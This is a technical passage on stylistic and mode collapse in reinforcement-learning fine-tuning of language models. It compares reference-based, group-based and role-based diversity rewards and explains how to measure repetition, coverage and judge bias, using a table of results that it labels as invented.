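Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *R²-Write*, found a larger difference with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model whose initial score was 71.84. PPO raised the score to 73.42 with separate grades and 78.42 with comparisons. GRPO raised it to 75.20 and 77.87, respectively.

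Their judge follows a list of criteria written for each request, and a second reward scores the model's reasoning. A language model finds each passage where the policy criticises its own draft. The passage gets +1 if it identifies a real problem and proposes a suitable change, and the final answer makes that change. Otherwise it gets −1. The average of these scores counts only when the answer at least ties with the reference, so the policy isn't rewarded for careful reasoning that leads to a bad answer. For a model that had already learned to revise its drafts, adding this reward raised the score from 82.22 to 83.80 and shortened the reasoning by about 20%.

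Liu and colleagues used synthetic reasoning to teach the model to revise, and their prompts encouraged phrases such as "Wait, I found that..." to make the reasoning sound less formulaic. These phrases could easily become overused too. The main results of both studies measure quality rather than variety, so they don't show whether this happened.

#### When the references are too good

Excellent references can make training worse. Lei and colleagues repeated their WritingBench experiment with references of different quality.

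| Source of the references | WritingBench score |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 83.71 |
| The policy's own earlier answers | 86.80 |
| Qwen-Plus | 86.98 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.15 |
| The best reference available for each prompt | 82.51 |

With the best references, the model ended up worse than it had been before reinforcement learning. Lei and colleagues explain that a policy rarely wins against references far better than its own answers, so it gets too few positive rewards early in training, which makes learning unstable.

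The problem is easiest to see with GRPO. If each answer has a 2% chance of winning and otherwise loses, about 85% of groups of eight contain no win, and the policy learns nothing from them. If the chance is 30%, only 6% of groups have no win. Most of Lei and colleagues' runs used PPO, which doesn't compare answers within a group, but it also learns little from a reward that is nearly always zero.

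Their solution is to give each prompt a series of references, each slightly better than the last. The first is usually comparable to what the policy can already write, and each time the policy beats a reference, the next one replaces it. This raised the average score on three writing benchmarks from 82.17 to 84.49. The score was 83.41 without any schedule and 83.83 with a fixed one, although the differences between schedules are not much larger than the variation between repeated evaluations.

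This is a problem for anyone who has paid professional writers for references. A small model can imitate those answers from the start but may be unable to beat them for a long time. The ladder makes them usable, but it doesn't encourage variety. It compares the policy with one reference at a time, in order of quality, and drops a distinctive reference near the bottom once the policy has beaten it.

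### The best match and the average match

Similarity rewards raise a different problem when a prompt has several references. Suppose there are four, each in a different style. An answer in style 1 has a similarity of 0.9 to the style 1 reference, and an answer in any other style has a similarity of 0.8 to the reference in that style. Its similarity to a reference in a different style is always 0.4. A policy could also write an answer that blends all four styles and has a similarity of 0.6 to each reference.

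A developer might reward each answer for its similarity to the closest of the four references, or for its average similarity to all four. The developer could also score a group of answers together, by taking the similarity between each reference and the closest answer in the group, then averaging the four results. The table gives the average reward under each rule.

| What the policy writes | Best match | Average match | Group score |
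|---|---|---|---|
| Always style 1 | 0.9 | 0.525 | 0.525 |
| One answer in each style | 0.825 | 0.506 | 0.825 |
| Always the blend | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The best-match rule favours style 1, even though an answer can follow any reference. The policy scores 0.9 by always using style 1 and only 0.825 by using all four. If the starting model uses the styles equally, the best policy under a KL penalty uses style 1 in 71% of answers when $\beta$ is 0.05 and in more than 99.9% when $\beta$ is 0.01.

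Style 1 may score 0.1 higher only because plain prose is easier to match closely than a dialogue, which can go in many more directions, and not because the style is better. Plain prose would then have the advantage on every prompt, and the policy would learn to use it everywhere, even though the curator had supplied a dialogue each time.

Making the scores equal would remove this pressure, but it wouldn't bring back a style that the starting model seldom used, and common styles could still become self-reinforcing during training.

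The average-match rule favours the blend. When the measure is cosine similarity and every embedding has length 1, an answer's average similarity to $n$ references is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_y \cdot e_i = e_y \cdot \bar{e}$$

where $e_y$ is the answer's embedding, $e_i$ is that of reference $i$, and $\bar{e}$ is the average of the reference embeddings. The reward therefore depends only on how well the answer lines up with the centre of the set. The ideal answer to the question about compound interest might start from the formula, turn to a savings account and finish with two lines of dialogue. A curator who adds a fifth style only moves the centre.

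RLVRR chooses the best-matching reference for each key point instead of for the whole answer, so an answer can combine points from different references and still get full marks. This is useful for content, where a complete answer may draw on several sources, but the policy can still give the same combination every time.

### Half a million references and one favourite template

An early experiment shows how little a large set of references can help. In *BERT as a Teacher*, Schmidt and Hofmann (2020) trained a small neural network to write single sentences without a prompt. They used 500,000 short sentences from a collection of books as references, and the reward for each generated sentence was its similarity to the closest reference.

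The network first learned to imitate the sentences. Reinforcement learning then rewarded its output either for word overlap, as in BLEU, or for a combination of BLEU and BERT-grams. BERT-grams compare each word's embedding in its context with up to 100 typical uses of that word in the books. Direct speech appeared in 40% of the original sentences, but in 99% of those from the network trained on word overlap and 95% of those from the network trained on the combined reward. Typical outputs named someone and added a short remark, as in "jacques, i'll kill him."

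A measure of quality would not have revealed the problem. The researchers used GPT-2, an older language model, to score how predictable the sentences were, where lower is better. The combined reward reduced the score from 944 after imitation to 118, close to the 111 for real sentences. In a batch of 600 outputs, 86% were unique. But the proportion of distinct two-word sequences fell from 0.72 to 0.13 because the network kept filling in the same few templates.

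The training already included a bonus for randomness, without which the network would tend to settle on a single good sentence. When Schmidt and Hofmann increased the bonus to recover some variety, the output immediately became extremely random. They describe balancing quality and diversity as the hardest part of the training.

A 2020 network that writes without prompts is very different from a modern chatbot, and the experiment doesn't show why direct speech came to dominate. The scoring was also more lenient than a best match to one sentence, because different parts of an output could match different references. Still, the policy lost most of the variety in the references, even though they were real human writing and far more numerous than any curated set for a single prompt.

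### Rewarding the whole group

The group score in the table avoids both problems. If every answer is in style 1, the best matches to the four references are 0.9, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, which average 0.525. One answer in each style raises the average to 0.825, and the blend still scores 0.6.

The developer still has to divide this score among the answers. If all four received 0.825, every advantage would be zero. It is better to give each answer the amount by which the group's score would fall without it. The same calculation can identify redundant references.

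Suppose three answers are in style 1 and one is in style 2. The group scores 0.625. Removing the style 2 answer would lower the score to 0.525, so that answer earns 0.1. Removing one style 1 answer would leave the score unchanged, because two others would remain, so each style 1 answer earns zero. The policy therefore learns to use style 2 more often. Under the best-match rule, it would have learned to use style 2 less often, since each style 1 answer would have earned 0.9 and the style 2 answer 0.8.

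If all four answers are in style 1, none of them contributes anything, so the advantages are zero. This reward therefore has to start before the collapse is complete, as does a penalty on an over-used expression.

Small groups can also miss some styles by chance. A policy that uses the four styles equally, and draws each answer independently, produces all four in 9% of groups of four. Its average group score is about 0.69, which is higher than the blend's but well below 0.825. With 16 answers per group, the average rises to 0.82. Style 1 keeps a slight advantage because it matches its reference more closely, so for groups of four, the policy with the highest average score uses style 1 about 29% of the time and each of the others about 24%.

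Alternatively, the developer can assign the style beforehand. For example, the prompt asks for a dialogue, and the reward compares the answer only with the dialogue reference. If every answer in a GRPO group has the same assigned style, an answer in that style scores 0.8 or 0.9 and an answer in the wrong one scores 0.4. The styles no longer compete, so it doesn't matter that style 1 is easier to match. But users seldom specify a style, so the application has to choose one at random for each request, or the model may use its default style.

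Varied references therefore protect variety only if the reward applies to the group or the developer assigns the style beforehand. Under the best-match and average-match rules, a policy trained on four references can end up as narrow as one trained on a single reference.

### Numbered roles

MODA, the method in *Forty Shades of Blue*, assigns roles and rewards differences within a group. It uses no reference answers. For each prompt, the policy generates six answers, each under a short instruction such as "You are role 3". The roles have no descriptions, so the policy has to learn how they should differ.

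An answer's diversity reward depends on its nearest neighbour in the group:

$$d_i = \min_{j \neq i} \frac{1 - \cos(e_i, e_j)}{2}$$

Two nearly identical answers both earn almost no reward, however much they differ from the other four. To set the quality threshold for earning this reward, the researchers have a reward model score five answers that the starting model wrote to the same prompt. They then take the lowest score and add a fraction of the gap between the average and highest scores. Further penalties discourage excessive length, switching languages and mentioning the role.

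The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 10,000 prompts and tested it on two benchmarks of open-ended requests and two of scientific ideas, with its reasoning step switched off. The average distance between answers to the same prompt rose from 0.164 to 0.419, compared with 0.271 for DivPO, the preference method that favours unusual good answers. The estimated number of effectively different answers rose from 2.0 to 3.9. Asked 100 times for a shade of blue, the trained model named 40 different shades and the starting model named 18.

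Training raised the distance between answers by 77% over what the starting model achieved with the same role instructions, so roles alone do not explain these gains. Training with only the quality reward made the answers less varied than role instructions alone did. Removing the quality reward instead produced the most varied answers, but accuracy collapsed whenever the model used its roles.

The model's average score on seven general tests also rose, from 62.9% to 73.2%. Most of the gain came from two multiple-choice tests on which the starting model had done badly, so it may partly reflect better handling of the format. With reasoning switched on, the average rose by only one point.

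#### Where the roles fell short

On PreScience, which asks for the title and abstract of a plausible future paper, the distance between answers barely changed, from 0.155 to 0.176, and quality fell slightly.

The results with reasoning switched on look almost too good. On one set of open-ended requests, the distance between answers rose from 0.136 to 0.909. If this is one minus the cosine similarity, answers to the same request had an average similarity of about 0.09, roughly that expected of unrelated texts. The quality figure beside this result is the model's accuracy on the general tests, where it wasn't using roles, so it doesn't show whether the varied answers were good. On NoveltyBench, another set of open-ended requests, quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39 in the same setting.

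The sample answers also suggest that training can replace one repeated pattern with another. When asked to name a well-received book, the starting model gave *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. The trained model gave six different books, but four of them were *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. Three of the six answers also explained the choice under a version of the heading "Why it's well-received". This is only one example, but an embedding distance based on meaning would give little reward for changing the heading.

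When the role is left out, the model returns to its standard behaviour. The researchers present this as an advantage because some questions, such as one about Einstein's birthday, need only one answer. But it also means that training with roles doesn't fix stylistic collapse for people who use the model without one.

### Comparing answers with one another

*Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces PPR-GDE, a method developed for role-playing that doesn't use reference answers either. It divides the policy's answers to a prompt into random pairs, and a judge picks the better answer in each pair. The judge sees every pair twice, once in each order. If its two choices differ, both answers are dropped from that training step. Each answer's opponent comes from the same policy and improves along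 with it, so the policy is never compared with a reference that it can't beat.

Winning answers earn a positive reward and losing answers a negative one. The shortest winner gets the full reward, and a winner twice as long gets half. This discourages padding, but it could also favour short answers where a longer one would serve the user better.

The method then adds a reward for diversity. It divides the answers into small subgroups, finds the average embedding of each subgroup, and measures how far each answer is from that average. The furthest answer gets a bonus of 1, the nearest gets 0, and the others fall in between. Suppose a subgroup has three nearly identical answers and one that differs. The average lies close to the three, so the fourth gets the whole bonus. If all the distances are about the same, no answer gets a bonus.

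Unlike MODA, PPR-GDE has no quality threshold for the bonus. If a win scores 1, a loss scores −1 and the diversity reward has a weight of 0.5, the most unusual answer in a subgroup can lose its comparison and end at −0.5, while the most typical loser ends at −1. Training discourages both, but it discourages the unusual one less, even if that answer is unusual because it doesn't address the prompt.

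Cao and colleagues trained three Qwen models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters. They report that PPR-GDE produced on average 30% more clusters of meaning within a group of answers, and that the policy's randomness declined more slowly than with ordinary GRPO. The slower decline is useful, but it doesn't show how much randomness would remain after a longer run.

Like the similarity penalty in *PEER*, the diversity rewards in MODA and PPR-GDE compare only answers to the same prompt, so they may not reduce repetition across prompts. A reward that scored a group of answers against references could help, because good references also vary in their openings and structures across prompts. None of these experiments included such a reward, which would need a similarity measure that responds to style.

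## Testing whether a defence prevented collapse

A model that stops using the words on a banlist may still have adopted new stock phrases, or it may give every answer the same structure. A developer therefore needs to measure the variety and quality of the answers as well as how often the banned words appear.

The test needs prompts that the model did not see in training, and two sets of samples. One answer to each of 1,000 prompts will show which habits recur across prompts, and 16 answers to each of 100 prompts will show how much answers to the same prompt differ. Every model in the comparison should get the same prompts and sampling settings.

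Small changes in a prompt can have large effects. In *AlienBench*, Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen (2026) asked ten models to describe alien creatures and counted how many of ten features, such as symmetry and locomotion, differed in kind from those of Earth animals. GPT-6 Luna averaged 0.3 such features when the prompt specified a planet with strong gravity, and 8.8 when it asked for a creature as different as possible from any on Earth. A prompt that asks for originality shows what a model can do, but a test for collapse should use ordinary prompts because those are what most users send.

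### Listed expressions and new ones

The banlist rate is the number of listed expressions per 1,000 words. A 500-word answer with two listed expressions has a rate of 4. Dividing by length keeps short answers from looking better just because they contain fewer words. The subject also affects the rate, since a prompt about weaving will produce legitimate uses of "tapestry".

Incoherent text can have a very low rate of listed phrases. For example, shuffling the words of an answer removes almost every listed phrase, although any listed single words remain.

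To catch substitution, the developer repeats the original search after training and makes a fresh list of the expressions that the model now over-uses. The total over-use on this list $L$ is

$$E = \sum_{w \in L} \bigl(f_M(w) - f_H(w)\bigr)$$

where $f_M(w)$ and $f_H(w)$ are the number of times that expression $w$ appears per 1,000 words in the model's answers and in human text. Suppose people use "tapestry" and "mosaic" 0.1 times each. Before training with a penalty, the model uses "tapestry" 2 times and "mosaic" 0.1 times, and afterwards the figures are 0.1 and 1.9. The banlist rate for "tapestry" has fallen by 95%, but the total over-use has only gone from 1.9 to 1.8.

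As with the original banlist, the human text should cover the same subjects as the answers. It is also best to build the list from half of the model's answers and calculate $E$ on the other half, because some expressions make the list by luck and their rates will drop in new text. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) saw this effect in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* when they chose pairs of stories that differed widely in predictability. The gap was about a third smaller when they measured the pairs on text they had not used to choose them.

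### Repetition across prompts

Matthews and Hamilton's study of 1.13 million poems is a good example of how to measure repetition on a large scale. They had 19 models each write one prompt for every combination of form and topic, so that no single wording could shape the results. Sixteen of the models then answered all 70,680 prompts.

To compare two poems, they used Jaccard similarity, the share of different content words that the poems have in common:

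$$J(i,j) = \frac{|W_i \cap W_j|}{|W_i \cup W_j|}$$

Here $W_i$ is the set of content words in poem $i$. If two poems each contain 30 different content words and share 8, they have 52 different content words between them, so their similarity is 8/52, or about 0.15.

The researchers compared poems that the same model had written in the same form and on the same topic. Average similarity ranged from 0.096 for the largest OLMo model to 0.148 for the two smallest Qwen models. Haiku were the most similar (0.159) and couplets the least (0.082).

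Two poems about the sea will share some words whoever writes them, so Matthews and Hamilton also compared poems of the same form and topic by randomly chosen models. These were less alike than poems by any single model, which means a shared topic can't explain all the similarity between one model's poems. A developer testing a defence can make the same comparison.

Jaccard similarity ignores word order, so shuffling the words in every poem would leave it unchanged. It also depends on length, because an answer with 20 different words and one with 100 can't score above 0.2, even if the longer one contains every word of the shorter. And a single word that appears in every answer barely affects it. If the two 30-word poems both contain "light", replacing it with a different word in each poem lowers their similarity only from 0.15 to 0.13.

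Counting the share of answers that contain each word shows such habits much more clearly. Every model favoured "light", but other favourites were each specific to one model family. The Gemma 3 models used "plea" in 26% to 53% of their poems, and no other model used it in more than 2%, so an average over all the models would have made it look like a minor habit. Only Gemma models used "initially", and Qwen models used the odd word "unrelentless" in 20 poems.

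### How rare words hide repetition

Suppose a model begins 90% of its answers with the same opening and uses 100 other openings 0.1% of the time each. It has 101 different openings, which sounds varied. But the chance that two random answers share an opening is

$$C = \sum_i p_i^2 = 0.9^2 + 100 \times 0.001^2 \approx 0.81$$

where $p_i$ is the share of answers with opening $i$. A model that used only 20 openings, but used them equally often, would have a $C$ of 0.05. Readers would find it far more varied, although a count of different openings would rank it much lower.

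A word that appears once in 70,000 poems adds as much to the count of distinct words as one that appears in half of them, so measures that increase with vocabulary size, including Antislop's diversity index, can miss a habit that readers would notice.

In Matthews and Hamilton's study, the model-generated poems repeated their most common rhymes and words more than the human poems did. The top 1% of rhyming pairs accounted for 30.7% to 49.8% of occurrences, compared with 11.87% in the human poems. The top 1% of content words accounted for 46.3% to 61.5%, compared with 24.89% in the human poems.

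These comparisons probably exaggerate the gap. As a collection grows, it gains more rare words, so the top 1% contains more words and usually covers a larger share of the text. Each model wrote about 70,000 poems, while the human collection has 1,442. It would be fairer to draw 1,442 poems at random from each model, with a similar mix of forms and topics, and recalculate the share.

One measure of repetition isn't enough. The smallest Gemma model tied for the lowest concentration of words in the study, but it had the highest concentration of rhyming pairs and used "plea" in more than half of its poems.

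### Variety within a prompt

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ. It contains 1,100 prompts that each have many good answers, such as "Tell me a riddle", and the model answers each prompt ten times. A classifier puts two answers in the same group if a user who had seen one would gain little from the other. The distinct score is the number of groups, from 1 to 10.

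The utility score also takes quality into account:

$$\text{utility} = \frac{1-p}{1-p^{10}} \sum_{i=1}^{10} p^{\,i-1}\, n_i\, u_i$$

Here $u_i$ is the quality of answer $i$ on a scale of 1 to 10, according to a reward model, and $n_i$ is 1 if the answer starts a new group and 0 if it repeats an earlier one. The number $p$ is the chance that the user asks for another answer, which Zhang and colleagues set at 0.8. A model that gives the same answer of quality 8 ten times gets a utility of 1.8, while a model that gives ten different answers of that quality gets 8.

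The original study tested 20 models. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam et al., 2026) later reported scores for four newer ones, which are the first four in this table.

| Model | Distinct answers out of 10 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 3.71 | 3.43 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3.23 | 3.31 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 2.93 | 3.19 |
| Mercury 2 | 2.47 | 2.89 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
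| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

The newer models give about three different answers in ten attempts, much like GPT-4o. Llama 3.2 1B gives nearly seven, but its low utility suggests that many of them are poor.

Published NoveltyBench results seem to omit current flagship models. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026), which collects scores from several creativity benchmarks, has no NoveltyBench score even for Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Other recent work uses NoveltyBench to test remedies. In *Shared Nature, Unique Nurture* (2026), for example, a prompting method raised GPT-4o mini's distinct score by 28%.

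The scores in the NoveltyBench paper are the better ones to use when comparing new results with old ones. On the benchmark's website, the distinct scores are all exactly 1 higher, so GPT-4o mini has 3.65 instead of 2.65. Inspect Evals' *NoveltyBench*, a separate version of the test, gave that model 2.62, which supports the paper's figure. The classifier also disagrees with people fairly often. It matched human labels on 79% of 100 test pairs according to the paper's main text, and on 71% according to the appendix.

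NoveltyBench has a more serious limitation as a test for stylistic collapse, because it deliberately ignores differences in style, tone and length. Ten stories with different plots could get a perfect distinct score even if they all used the same voice and opening. A developer should therefore also calculate the average distance between the answers' embeddings, as when choosing references, but with an embedding model trained to recognise authors.

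#### Length and broken text

Differences in length can distort measures of variety and novelty. In *AlienBench*, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged more unearthly features per description than GPT-6 Astra (5.1 against 4.4), but Astra had more per 100 tokens (0.43 against 0.16). A feature that the description doesn't mention counts as Earth-like, so a longer description has more chances to score. Dividing by length, however, penalises a model for adding useful detail. Comparing answers of similar length avoids both problems.

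Nonsensical answers also look varied, because they rarely resemble good ones. When Nik Khah and Bahreini raised a model's sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.3, its stories became much harder to predict, but some stopped making sense. In one, a map shows a river that, according to the next line, "hasn't existed for centuries". A developer who measured only variety would have counted this as an improvement.

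*GENIE* (2026) discards answers below a minimum coherence score before it measures novelty. That is sensible, but the developer should also report how many answers each model lost. Otherwise, the filter would hide the problem if a defence made a fifth of a model's answers incoherent.

### Coverage of held-out styles

A model can vary its answers and still never use some good styles. To measure this, the developer sets aside a group of reference answers that play no part in training, preferably by different writers, and sorts them by style. Coverage is then

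$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{number of held-out styles that the model uses in at least 5\% of its answers}}{\text{number of held-out styles}}$$

If the references contain ten styles, such as dialogue, step-by-step explanation and personal letter, and the model uses four of them often enough to count, its coverage is 40%.

The 5% minimum matters because a single appearance is weak evidence of what users will see, and larger samples catch more rare styles. A style that a model uses 2% of the time has an 18% chance of appearing at least once in ten answers and an 87% chance in 100.

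The measure's accuracy depends on the method for recognising styles. Ordinary embeddings respond too weakly to style, and a simple layout test may accept gibberish if each line starts with a speaker's name. People should therefore label some answers from every model in the test to check the automatic labels. Maximum mean discrepancy can compare the answers with the held-out references without labels, but it doesn't show which styles are missing.

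### Blind comparisons by readers

More variety is of little use if the answers get worse. According to *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), human judges did not consider 91% of expressions with highly unusual word sequences creative.

*Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* combines originality and quality in a harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. A text that scores 0.9 for originality and 0.1 for quality gets 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.5. A polished but unoriginal text with the reverse scores also gets 0.18, so it is better to report originality and quality separately when testing a defence.

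Readers should compare two answers to the same prompt, in random order, without knowing which model wrote them. The quality score is the share of comparisons that a model wins:

$$\text{win rate} = \frac{\text{wins} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ties}}{\text{comparisons}}$$

With 400 independent comparisons, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points, so a win rate of 52% doesn't show that one model is better. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) argues that people and models both judge a text differently when they believe a person wrote it, so hiding the source is important.

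*CreativityNeuro* (Schapiro, Park and colleagues, 2026) is a useful example of a blind study. The researchers strengthened certain weights in six models to make their answers more original, then recruited 720 people to rate the answers. Each person rated five answers from an original model and five from its altered version, in random order and without labels. The researchers adjusted the ratings for differences in how people used the scale. On a test that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects, originality rose but usefulness fell. The study could easily have missed this loss if it had asked only a single question about creativity.

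The study used only 20 answers per task from each version of a model. Asking more people to rate the same 20 answers makes their scores more precise, but it doesn't show how good the model's other answers are. Collecting a few ratings for each of many answers is a better way to test a defence.

Readers will often disagree. Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Human Creativity Benchmark* that disagreement among creative professionals reflects real differences in taste. A style that 45% of readers prefer is worth keeping, so the results should include the vote split as well as the winning model.

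Readers also need to see several answers at once to notice repetition. A second task could show them eight answers from each model, each to a different prompt, and ask which set sounds more like one writer.

### When the judge shares the model's taste

Many researchers use a judge model instead of human readers because it can compare thousands of answers quickly. If the judge's training made it favour the collapsed style, it will score a more varied model too low. Using the same model in training and testing adds to the risk. For example, Dynalize's gains in story quality are based on ratings from the model that wrote its penalties.

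There is good evidence that some judge models have stylistic preferences that readers don't share. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five judge models chose text with headings, lists and similar formatting 17 to 40 percentage points more often than people did. That comparison used only 30 pairs of texts, and one person's choices looked like random clicking. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), model reviewers preferred research papers that models had written. When a model reworded human-written papers without changing their content, most features of their style moved closer to those of model-written papers, and their scores rose. The rewording may also have made the papers clearer, so some of the increase could be deserved.

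Nik Khah and Bahreini tested whether post-training makes model judges prefer more predictable writing. They used two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, and had the model from each training stage judge 200 pairs of stories written by the other family. When they asked which story was better, they detected no increase in the preference for the more predictable one. They estimate any increase was at most about 5 percentage points, even for pairs with a wide gap in predictability.

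This is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show that the judges were neutral, since the untrained OLMo-2 model already leaned towards predictable stories. When asked which of two texts was more creative, none of the five post-trained judges reliably preferred a story to the same words in random order, and one chose the scrambled version 87% of the time. When asked which text was better, they passed this check but recognised a story written for the wrong prompt only 50% to 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A model that ignores its prompts will produce very varied answers, and these judges would often fail to notice that the answers don't fit the prompts.

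The judges were small models, and larger ones may do better, but it still makes sense to test any judge on scrambled stories and stories for the wrong prompt before relying on it. Showing each pair in both orders helps with position bias, and matching the answers' lengths helps with length bias. People should also rate a sample from every comparison, because a judge can agree with readers about most pairs and still consistently undervalue the answers from one defence.

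### Comparing the defences in four arms

Paech et al. and Baldo et al. tested methods that suppress expressions or faults, while Chung et al., Lanchantin et al. and Springer et al. tested ways to train for diversity. None compared a word penalty with diverse references on the same starting model. Their results come from different models, prompts and measures, so they can't show which defence works better.

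A direct comparison would train the same starting model with no defence, with a penalty, with diverse references, and with both. All four runs should use the same reward model, $\beta$, training prompts and number of rollouts. The two runs with references also need some fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, so the other two should get the same amount of fine-tuning on an equal number of ordinary answers. Otherwise, any advantage of the references could come from the extra training.

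Each arm needs several runs with different random seeds, because a habit may appear in one run but not in another. The developer should also choose settings, such as the penalty weight, on one set of prompts and test on another. *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box* (2025) tunes its methods on one part of NoveltyBench and reports results on the other over five seeds.

The figures in the table below are invented. Each is an average over five runs, except those for the starting model, which is the same in every arm.

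| Invented results | Starting model | No defence | Penalty | References | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed expressions per 1,000 words | 2.0 | 9.0 | 0.8 | 4.5 | 0.7 |
| Over-use on a fresh list, per 1,000 words | 2.5 | 10.0 | 9.2 | 4.6 | 2.4 |
| Chance that answers to two different prompts share an opening | 3% | 30% | 27% | 10% | 5% |
| Average style distance between answers to one prompt | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
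| Coverage of ten held-out styles | 70% | 30% | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| Win rate against the model with no defence | 35% | – | 51% | 54% | 57% |

The banlist rate alone overstates the penalty's success. The penalty removes 91% of the listed expressions, but over-use on the fresh list barely falls, so the model has replaced the old phrases with new ones. Its openings are almost as repetitive as before, and it still uses only three of the ten styles.

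If the fresh list had shown over-use of 2.0 instead of 9.2, the penalty would have suppressed the phrases without the model substituting others. But it would not have restored any of the lost styles, since coverage would still have been 30%.

Diverse reference answers show the opposite pattern. The model still uses half as many listed expressions as it does with no defence, but it has regained most of its variety within prompts and all of its coverage. Readers like its answers at least as much as those of the undefended model, so the extra variety doesn't come from broken text. If its win rate had been 25%, broken text might have explained the same diversity figures.

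The fourth arm shows whether the defences make each other more effective. The penalty alone lowers over-use on the fresh list by 0.8. Adding the penalty to the references lowers over-use by a further 2.2, perhaps because the model has learned other ways to write and doesn't rely on one substitute.

The spread between runs determines how far to trust such differences. Suppose coverage is between 20% and 40% in the five runs with no defence, and between 60% and 80% in the five with references. If the references had no effect, the chance that all five of their runs would have higher coverage than every run with no defence is 1 in 252. If the ranges for the penalty and no defence overlap almost completely, the test has found no effect of the penalty on coverage, even if each run produced many thousands of answers.
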